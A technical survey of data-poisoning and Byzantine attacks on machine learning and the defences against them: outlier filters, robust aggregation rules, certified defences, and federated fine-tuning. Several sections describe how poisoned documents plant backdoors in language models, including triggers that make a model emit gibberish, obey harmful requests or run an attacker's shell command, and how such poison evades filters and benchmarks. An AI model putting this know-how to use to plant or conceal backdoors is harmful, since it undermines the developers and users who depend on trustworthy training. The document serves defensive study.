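Every outlier filter relies on harmful examples looking unusual. The guarantees behind filtering also require that harmful examples do damage only when they make up a sizeable share of the data, that training finds a good model, that the defender knows roughly how much clean data vary, and that most of the data are honest. Researchers have found realistic cases in which each condition fails.

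### The worst attack on a fixed filter

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore seeks a bound that covers every attack on a given filter. The attacker sees n clean examples and adds εn more, so an ε of 30% means three planted examples for every ten clean ones. The defender discards everything outside a region F and trains a linear classifier on the rest. F excludes examples far from the centre of their class, or far out along the line joining the two class centres.

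For any parameters θ, the following quantity limits the trained model's average loss on the clean data:

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on clean data is at most its loss on clean and planted data together. Training minimizes this combined loss, so it is at least as high for any other θ. No planted example that passes the filter can give θ a loss above its maximum over F. Every θ therefore gives a valid upper bound on the trained model's clean loss, and an algorithm can search for the θ with the lowest bound.

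To extend this result to test data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that training and test loss are close and that filtering out a few clean examples hardly changes the model. The calculation also needs the clean data, so it helps with designing a filter but can't guarantee how a deployed model will perform.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests a filter that knows the true class centres, which a real defender would not. This filter worked on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7, which contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. With 30% poison, no attack tested raised the test error above 4% on either dataset, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Those reviews have 89,527 word features, many of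 them irrelevant to the label, which gives an attacker many ways to add poison that the filter accepts.

### Poison that looks normal

A year later, the same three researchers attacked filters that defenders can actually build. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them, which score an example by:

- its distance from the centre of its class;
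- its distance from that centre along the line between the two centres;
- its loss under a model trained on all the data;
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour;
- how much of it lies outside the main directions of the data (the "SVD" filter).

Each filter removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and the attacker added at most 3%. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time against each attack and used the lowest resulting error, as if the defender had picked the best of the five.

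| Dataset | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | little change |

The same filters stopped older attacks, which were not adapted to any defence. A filter tested only against such attacks may therefore seem much safer than it is.

The successful attacks placed the planted examples in tight groups. Each example then has close neighbours, however far the group lies from the clean data, so a filter based on distance to neighbours keeps it. A large enough group also becomes one of the main directions of the data, so the SVD filter does not remove it. Neither filter made the attacks less effective. Koh and colleagues also proved that in many cases grouping does not weaken an attack. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression with a fixed convex region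 F, an attacker can repeat two distinct points to produce any model that the same total number of varied points could produce.

The spectral filter catches grouped poison more easily because it looks for outliers along the main directions of the data, while the SVD filter looks outside them. In Sever's own tests on the Enron emails, 3% poison raised the error to at most 13.5%, well below 24% but still more than four times the clean error.

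These are worst-case figures, because the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. A person might also have noticed the planted emails, which were lists of word counts that may not match any readable text. The attack was much weaker when Koh and colleagues restricted the attacker to real examples with reversed labels. That is less reassuring for preference data, where reversing a few labels is enough to change the result on a close question.

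### Why trimming by loss can delete the clean data

An obvious filter is to train a model and discard the examples it fits worst. This works against random errors, which the model has no consistent way to fit, but a coordinated group of false examples can shift the model until it fits them well and the clean examples badly.

A filter that removes high-loss examples can remove clean data and keep poisoned data when the poisoned examples form a local majority. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clean emails contain the word "invoice", and that all 20 are legitimate. An attacker adds 30 emails that contain the word and are labeled "spam", which make up under 3% of the resulting dataset. If the model has no other information that helps it classify these 50 emails, it will give each a spam probability of 30/50 = 0.6. The loss is then −ln 0.6 = 0.51 on each planted email and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 on each clean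 one. If the rest of the dataset is easy to classify, a filter that removes the 20 examples with the highest loss will remove the 20 clean "invoice" emails. The model is then retrained on a dataset in which the attacker planted every email that contains the word.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also observed that correlated outliers often have a lower loss than real data under the learned model. Trimming by loss still makes an attack harder. When Koh and colleagues ran an attack that didn't try to keep the planted examples' loss low, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10.0%, compared with 23.7% for the attack that did. The filter also limited the damage considerably when the attacker had wrongly guessed the defender's training algorithm or loss function.

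Stronger regularization, used as a defence, often increased the error in the experiments, even though it limits how far any one example can move the model. A heavily regularized model is less able to fit both a small planted group and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse.

### A few hundred documents

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor in a language model seems to stay nearly constant as the dataset grows. The guarantees for spectral filtering depend on the share ε, which suggests instead that an attacker needs more poison when the dataset is larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every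 size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice as much text. For each setup, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each version with three random seeds.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw over 20 times as much clean text.

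They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and poisoned the data to make it switch from English to German. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

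This is likely because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the planted association. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

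*SilentCall* (2026) supports the emphasis on the count of poisoned examples, but not the figure of 250. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

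In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, training models to run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. With poison at 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When it was a rare string of symbols instead, the figure was only 10.5%. A rate of 0.1% is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. At 0.0005%, roughly the amount that Souly and colleagues used, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. Harder behaviours therefore seem to need much more poison to work reliably. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters,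 but every model saw the same amount of text, so we can't use these runs to separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the data.

Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every training example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data fit a model that misbehaves only on the trigger as well as one that misbehaves throughout the task. Clean examples without the trigger favour the first. *SilentCall* similarly found that when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. This interaction between clean and poisoned data is a problem for any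 filter that evaluates examples one at a time, because whether an example is harmful can depend on the rest of the dataset.

Getting 250 documents into a web dataset also looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that attackers could use public comments to add text to 0.13% of documents, which is more than Wikipedia contributes. The added text did not seem to lower the documents' quality scores, so the usual quality filters would probably keep them.

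### Average error and rare triggers

Guarantees such as Sever's limit a model's average loss on clean data, and a backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger, $E_t$ the model's extra error on those inputs and $E_n$ its extra error on all others. A guarantee that the average extra error is at most δ means that

$$(1-q)\,E_n + q\,E_t \le \delta, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad E_t \le \frac{\delta}{q} \quad \text{if } E_n \ge 0.$$

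If δ is one percentage point and the trigger appears in one input in a million, the limit on $E_t$ is 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000. $E_t$ is an error rate and cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules out nothing. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, a backdoored model can have the lowest possible average loss. Convexity doesn't prevent this, because even the model with the lowest average loss can give any output on inputs that the average leaves out.

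The extra variance that a spectral filter relies on is also tiny at such a small poisoned share. Planted gradients at a distance D from the clean average add about εD² to the variance. When ε is 0.00016%, they add as much as the clean variance σ² only if D is σ/√ε, or about 790σ. Backdoor gradients 50σ from the average would add less than half a percent. Grouping examples by label raises the poisoned share in image datasets, but web text has no labels to group by.

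Overall model quality, by contrast, depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text and finds that it follows an approximate power law in the poison rate. A developer who monitors perplexity would notice heavy, indiscriminate poisoning but would probably miss an attack that uses only 250 documents.

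Ordinary tests miss backdoors for the same reason. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

### A flat spot is not always a good model

Sever's general theorem promises only an approximate critical point, and the loss of a deep network has many of these, of very different quality. Even a loss with a single parameter can have this problem:

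$$f(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + 0.3w + 0.31$$

This function is flat near w = −1.04, where the loss is about 0.005, and near w = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.60. A training run that starts at w = 2 and moves downhill in small steps stops near w = 0.96, the worse of the two points. Both results would count as a success under the theorem.

Steinhardt and colleagues say their bounds don't hold for non-convex losses because an attacker's planted examples might interfere with the optimization itself and leave the defender in a bad local minimum. Removing the examples afterwards may not undo the damage if the defender resumes training from the same parameters. Starting again from scratch avoids that problem but requires another full training run.

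The limit σ² on the variance of the clean gradients must also hold at every allowed setting of a deep network's parameters, and some settings produce enormous gradients. A σ large enough to cover those gradients would make the error bound too loose to be very useful. Diakonikolas and colleagues say Sever can handle neural networks, but their spam and drug experiments used only linear models.

### Unknown ε and unknown variance

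If the user's guess for Sever's σ is twice the true value, the error bound doubles. A guess that is too low makes the filter delete clean but unusual examples until the rest look uniform enough. The stopping rule that fits Sever's proof allows an average score of 12σ², so any guess below about 0.29 times the true value can put clean data over the limit.

If a filter estimates class centres from the training data, an attacker can shift those estimates by poisoning the data. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their image experiments with centres calculated from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, whereas no attack had raised it above 4% on either dataset when the filter knew the true centres. The poisoned examples moved the estimated centres, which changed the direction along which the filter measured distance, so it accepted poisoned examples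 well outside the original region. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were resilient.

A better estimator can reduce this problem, but no estimator can determine from the data alone whether an unusual group is honest. In the earlier backdoor example, shifting 5% of the examples raised the variance in one direction from 1 to 1.76. An attacker could have planted such a group, but it could also come from 5% of the labellers speaking a different dialect or holding a minority opinion. A defender who assumes that clean data has a variance of 1 will treat the group as suspicious, while one who assumes 2 will keep it. Knowing ε isn't enough either, because a filter that can remove 5% of the examples may remove the honest minority and leave the poison in place. The defender has to use outside information to decide how much honest disagreement to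 expect.

### When most of the data is false

When an attacker controls half or more of the data, no method can reliably recover a single correct answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what is still possible when α, the share of real data, may be below one half.

One option is list-decodable learning, an idea credited to Balcan and colleagues, in which the algorithm outputs a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be close to the truth. Suppose α, the fraction of honest data, is 20% and the data form five equally large, equally plausible clusters. The attacker may have made four of them, and nothing in the data shows which four. Reporting all five centres still narrows the possibilities from a whole space to five points. In general the list needs about 1/α entries, since an attacker who controls the remaining data can build that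 many convincing alternatives.

The learner can then use trusted data to choose from the list. In the semi-verified model, it also receives k examples that certainly come from the real distribution, where k can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions with standard deviation σ in each, the average of 100 trusted examples lies about σ√(10,000/100) = 10σ from the true mean, so it is a poor estimate by itself. But to choose between two candidate centres, the learner only needs to compare them along the line between them, where the error of that average is about σ/√100 = 0.1σ. Five candidates form ten pairs, and 100 trusted examples are enough to decide between the candidates in every pair unless two are very close together.

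The final answer can't be more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, which also limited the accuracy of semi-verified learning, and examines how accurate a list can be. Others had posed the open question of how small the error can be with a few trusted examples.

For a single preference question, the list adds nothing, because we already know the answer is either A or B. If 60% of honest people prefer A, a majority of 100 trusted answers will favour A about 97% of the time, so the untrusted answers aren't needed. Trusted answers are more useful when the candidates are whole reward models, because one set of trusted comparisons can test several candidates across many questions. This doesn't protect against backdoors, because two candidates that differ only when a trigger is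 present will score the same on every trusted example without the trigger.

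## Do medians, trimmed means and similar rules protect training when some contributors are malicious?

In joint training, the server usually can't see the training examples, so it can't filter out poisoned ones. In federated learning, for example, phones or hospitals keep their data and share only updates to a common model. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to m contributors. Each contributor computes a gradient on its own data, or trains for a few steps, and sends back the result. The server then combines the m messages into one update. Byzantine contributors may send any message, so the damage they can do depends largely on how the server combines the messages.

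The usual method is to take the average, which a single contributor can set to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that this is true of every weighted sum with fixed nonzero weights. If the others send $x_1, \dots, x_{m-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to equal U, they send

$$x_m = mU - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} x_i$$

An attacker who doesn't know the other messages can still wreck the average by sending a huge vector.

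### Rules that replace the average

Let q be the number of Byzantine contributors and ε = q/m their share, now counted in contributors instead of training examples. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that handle each coordinate j, meaning each model parameter, separately:

$$[\text{Median}]_j = \operatorname{median}\big([x_1]_j, \dots, [x_m]_j\big), \qquad [\text{Trimmed mean}]_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{i \in U_j}[x_i]_j$$

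The set $U_j$ leaves out the βm largest and βm smallest values in coordinate j, where β must be at least ε. The geometric median treats each message as a single point and returns the v that minimizes $\sum_i \lVert v - x_i \rVert$.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, returns one of the messages unchanged. Picking the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would fail against two attackers. One can send a vector so extreme that it drags the average far away, and the other can send that average, which then wins. Krum therefore counts only each message's nearest neighbours:

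$$\text{Krum} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the m − q − 2 messages closest to $x_i$. The rule requires 2q + 2 < m, so the number of attackers must be below m/2 − 1, which is slightly less than half of the contributors.

In many dimensions, a large change to a single parameter barely affects a message's distance from the others, for the same reason that distance checks miss displaced data points. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to close this gap. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected m − 2q messages. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the m − 4q selected values closest to their median:

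$$[\text{Bulyan}]_j = \frac{1}{m-4q}\sum_{i \in M_j}[x_i]_j$$

where $M_j$ holds those m − 4q messages. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway to order 1/√d in d dimensions, at some cost in batch size. Bulyan needs m ≥ 4q + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of attackers.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keeps every message but limits how far each can pull. It starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

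$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

A message within distance τ of v counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it were exactly τ away.

Suppose five honest contributors send 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.99 and their median is 1.0. Two attackers then either both send −20 or both send 0.8.

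| Rule | Attackers send −20 | Attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.01 | 0.94 |
| Median or geometric median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two values cut at each end | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Centred clipping, from v = 1.0 with τ = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Bulyan is omitted because it needs 11 contributors to tolerate two attackers. The other robust rules all withstand the crude attack that destroys the mean. But the subtle attack shifts them just as far, and its value of 0.8 wouldn't look suspicious.

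An error of 0.05 matters more near the end of training than it does while the true gradient is about 1, when the model still moves in the right direction. If we subtract 1 from every number, the honest gradients centre on zero, so training should stop, but the median is −0.05 and the model keeps moving. It stops only where the honest gradients are large enough to cancel the bias. If the bias is b and the loss has curvature μ, that point is b/μ from the optimum and has an excess loss of b²/(2μ), however many rounds the training lasts.

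### What the theorems guarantee

For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the expected update points within 90° of the true gradient g, provided that

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where σ is the noise of an honest gradient in each coordinate and η depends on m and q. For 50 contributors and 10 attackers, η is about 19.6, so the total noise of an honest gradient must stay below about 5% of the gradient's length. Contributors can reduce the noise by using larger batches of data. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, and *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that the condition therefore becomes harder to meet the better training goes.

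Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. They assume a strongly convex loss and n examples per contributor, all drawn from the same distribution. Leaving out logarithms and the dimension, the errors are of order

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac1n \ \ \text{(median)}, \qquad \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} \ \ \text{(trimmed mean)}$$

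They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the trimmed mean's rate. The first term comes from the attackers, and the second is the ordinary sampling error. With 100 contributors, 10,000 examples each and ε = 10%, both terms are 0.001. Recruiting 10,000 contributors instead reduces the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first unchanged, because the attackers' share is the same. The median has an extra 1/n term because the median of skewed data differs from the mean, but it needs milder assumptions about extreme gradients and doesn't require an estimate of ε.

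The dimension makes these results much weaker for large models. The trimmed-mean bound also contains a factor of d. The median theorem applies only if

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{m(1-\epsilon)}} + \frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt n} < \frac12$$

where S measures skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The middle term alone requires more than 4d contributors, so a model with a million parameters would need over four million of them.

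In practice, the rules work against simple attacks even when these conditions are far from met. Yin and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with about 8,000 parameters on 40 machines, two of which used false labels throughout. With averaging, the false labels reduced test accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

### Small shifts, repeated every round

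Attackers who stay within the normal spread of honest messages do much more damage. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested such attacks with 51 contributors on CIFAR-10, where a small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attackers shifted many parameters slightly in a consistent direction. In one experiment the attackers tried to ruin the model, and in another they tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a visible pattern.

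| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy, 20% attackers | Backdoor success, 24% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average. In an average, small shifts count only in proportion to the attackers' share, so the honest majority dilutes them. The robust rules discard honest messages at the extremes, which gives more weight to false ones near the middle. Krum may use a single false message as its entire output, and even 5% attackers reduced its accuracy by a third. Bulyan discards so many messages that 12 attackers among 51 contributors can supply 12 of the 27 messages it selects.

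Averaging still isn't safe, since one attacker who sends large values can control it. In another experiment by Baruch and colleagues, which used handwritten digits and larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging.

A small shift can reverse the update when honest gradients are noisy. *Fall of Empires* gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The mean of the honest gradients is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the server steps in the wrong direction.

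Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem if it looks at each round separately. They consider any method whose result stays the same when someone reshuffles the contributors' identities between rounds, which covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. With enough attackers, there is always a strongly convex problem on which the method's excess loss remains at least of order

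$$\frac{\epsilon\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where σ² is now the total variance of an honest gradient. This matches the b²/(2μ) above for a bias of order σ√ε, which is about as much as an attacker can hide in noise of size σ.

The reply is to use history. Each contributor keeps a running average of its own gradients, called momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

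In this formula, β sets how long the memory lasts. Averaging mostly cancels honest noise, which differs from round to round, but leaves a consistent shift unchanged. With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 gradients, and its noise has about 7% of the original standard deviation. A shift of half the original standard deviation, too small to detect in one round, is then about seven times the standard deviation of the averaged noise.

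With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1m + \epsilon\right)}$$

which approaches zero as training continues, even for non-convex losses. At ε = 10% and with 100 contributors, the term in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. The constants are large, though. For centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues prove only that one round's squared error is at most 4,000ερ², where ρ² bounds the average squared distance between two honest messages. At ε = 10%, the most their proof allows, that is 400ρ², far worse than picking one honest message at random. They say they did not try to optimize these figures.

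Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, 5 of them hostile (11 in one of the attacks). Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all tests and nearly matched training without attackers under the two small-shift attacks.

Momentum helps only if the attackers stay the same from round to round. If a different group can be malicious each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities. Registration may be practical for a group of hospitals, but a system that picks a few phones at random from millions each round will have little history for any of them.

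### Attacks that exploit dimension

With the median and the trimmed mean, small errors in separate coordinates add up, as they do with medians of data points. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares them with spectral aggregation, which applies the filter's variance test to the contributors' messages. If honest messages are known only to have variance at most σ² in every direction, the median and the trimmed mean can err by σ√(εd), while spectral aggregation keeps the filter's bound of order σ√ε. At ε = 10% and d = 1 million parameters, that is 316σ against 0.32σ, ignoring constants. Yin and colleagues get a better dependence on ε, but only by assuming more about the distribution of the gradients.

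The spectral guarantee is hard to keep at this scale because exact methods for finding the direction of greatest variance take time proportional to d³. Developers therefore split each message into blocks of, say, 1,000 parameters and filter each block separately. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found that an attacker can then introduce nearly the largest permitted error in every block. A network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 blocks, so the total error can be √1,700 ≈ 41 times the error in one block.

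With 20 hostile contributors out of 100, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Older attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5%. When the attackers could see only their own gradients, accuracy on the three datasets fell by 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. The effect of the attackers' share varied by dataset. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by over 70% when only 5% of contributors were hostile, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only a little over 20% when 10% were.

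Choudhary and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, because any fast rule with a dimension-free bound would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, at least for some datasets. This argument seems less decisive when there are few contributors. They note that approximate methods take time proportional to m²d. For 100 contributors (m) and 1.7 million parameters (d), that is about 10¹⁰ operations, compared with about 10¹⁸ for d³, so the server may not need blocks.

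But a hundred messages provide little information about variation in 1.7 million directions. If honest noise were equal in all of them, sampling alone would make the largest observed variance about (1 + √17,000)² ≈ 17,000 times the true one. An attacker could hide large manipulations within that excess variance. Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, which should help, but avoiding blocks would not by itself restore an error as small as 0.32σ.

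### Honest contributors who differ

Momentum removes noise that changes from round to round, but not lasting differences between contributors, such as those between a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic. Robust rules may treat these differences as attacks.

These rules can fail even when every contributor is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 16 honest contributors, making each class half as common as the one before, so that the first two classes made up about 75% of the data. Contributors computed each gradient from a single image. With the median or the geometric median, the model reached only about 75% accuracy because it learned the two common classes and ignored the other eight. With Krum, it also learned only those two. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not limit accuracy in this way, because they leave some weight on unusual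 gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues expect similar trouble in language tasks, where gradients often have extreme values.

Bucketing is one way to keep a robust rule from ignoring an honest minority. The server shuffles the messages, averages them in small groups and applies the rule to the group averages. Suppose that of 21 honest contributors, 14 send 0 and 7 send 3. The mean is 1, but the median is 0. If the server forms seven random groups of three, the median of the group averages is 1 in about 99% of shuffles. However, one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. Four attackers among the 21 contributors could therefore control four of the seven averages, and with them the median. Without bucketing, they would need 11 attackers to control the median.

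Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each message with the average of the m − q messages closest to it, including itself, before the server applies the robust rule. In the same example, if the server allows for three attackers, each 0 becomes 0.67 and each 3 becomes 1.17. The median is now 0.67, which is closer to 1 than before. Mixing does not multiply the number of hostile messages, as bucketing can, but the server has to compute the distance between every pair of messages.

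Neither method can remove all of the error, because the server may be unable to tell an unusual honest contributor from an attacker. Suppose ten hospitals train one parameter w, and hospital i has loss $(w - a_i)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = a_i$. Nine hospitals act as if their value were 0, and the tenth acts as if its value were 10. If the tenth is the attacker, the best w for the honest hospitals is 0. If the tenth is honest and one of the other nine is lying, the best w is 10/9, or about 1.11. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so in at least one case its final w must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56, from the best value.

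The same argument gives a general error floor. Let ζ² be the variance of the honest contributors' own average gradients, and suppose a small share ε of contributors sits at distance D from the rest. If they are honest, then ζ² is about εD² and they move the honest mean by about εD. The server can't tell whether to include them, so its squared error in the worse case is at least about

$$\left(\frac{\epsilon D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\epsilon\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

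More training rounds, more contributors and larger batches do not lower this error floor. Only a smaller share of attackers, more similar contributors or outside information can lower it.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Contributors who fine-tune a language model together usually send LoRA updates instead of full gradients. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) writes it as

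$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where A and B are thin matrices, r is their inner dimension (the rank) and α is a constant. This shortens the messages, but it also makes distances between them less meaningful, because different factors can produce the same correction. If one contributor has A = B = 1 and another A = B = −1, both have made the same change, BA = 1. Averaging their factors gives A = B = 0 and cancels it. A rule based on distances would see two contributors who agree perfectly as opposites. Starting everyone from the same random values makes this less likely.

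*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that the traditional statistical defences fail in this kind of fine-tuning. Its method trains a classifier to recognize malicious LoRA updates, and it improved robustness across several language models and proportions of attackers. *FedLNS* (2026) argues that such a classifier needs labelled examples of benign and malicious updates, which suggests that it could miss a new kind of attack. *Safe-FedLLM* lists further limits: contributors must use the random seed used to train the classifier, a new base model needs a new or adapted classifier, and updates may drift over many rounds until the classifier no longer recognizes them.

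A malicious contributor may also want to change one specific behavior rather than break the whole model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious contributors made a jointly trained model refuse requests about a chosen topic. The refusal rate rose as their share increased from 1% to 20%. General helpfulness and safety began to fall only at 20%, so a developer who tracked only those two measures could miss an attack by a smaller group.

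In preference data, honest disagreement and an attack can be identical. A contributor who sincerely prefers answer B to answer A computes the same DPO gradient as an attacker who prefers A but reports B. *Vision Paper* (2026), which argues for decentralized preference training, compares a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation, and states that no existing method handles this case.

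The paper suggests adding a small set of trusted contributors and rejecting updates that differ too much from theirs in direction or size. It also suggests comparing proposed preferences on safe prompts with behaviour already known to be safe. According to the paper, both ideas only make attacks harder and do not resolve the underlying ambiguity. If none of the trusted contributors comes from the distrustful community, the server will reject that community's honest updates along with the attacker's.

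## What can be certified about a model trained on poisoned data?

Filters and robust averages limit a model's overall error, but a backdoor that affects only a few inputs can remain without exceeding that limit. A poisoning certificate covers one output at a time. It assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker changed, but nothing about what clean or poisoned examples look like. To produce certificates, the developer usually has to train many models, each on a small part of the data.

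### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, published the simplest method of this kind, known as DPA:

1. Assign each training example to one of S groups, called shards, by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give a new input to all S models and output the answer with the most votes.

For images, Levine and Feizi computed the shard number from the sum of the pixel values. If they had assigned examples to shards in rotation, one example inserted at the front would have pushed all the later ones into different shards. Training must also be deterministic, so they sorted the examples in each shard and fixed the random seeds.

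Inserting or deleting an example changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst, that a single example lets the attacker dictate that model's vote. The most damaging use of it is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k insertions or deletions cannot change the answer as long as

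$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

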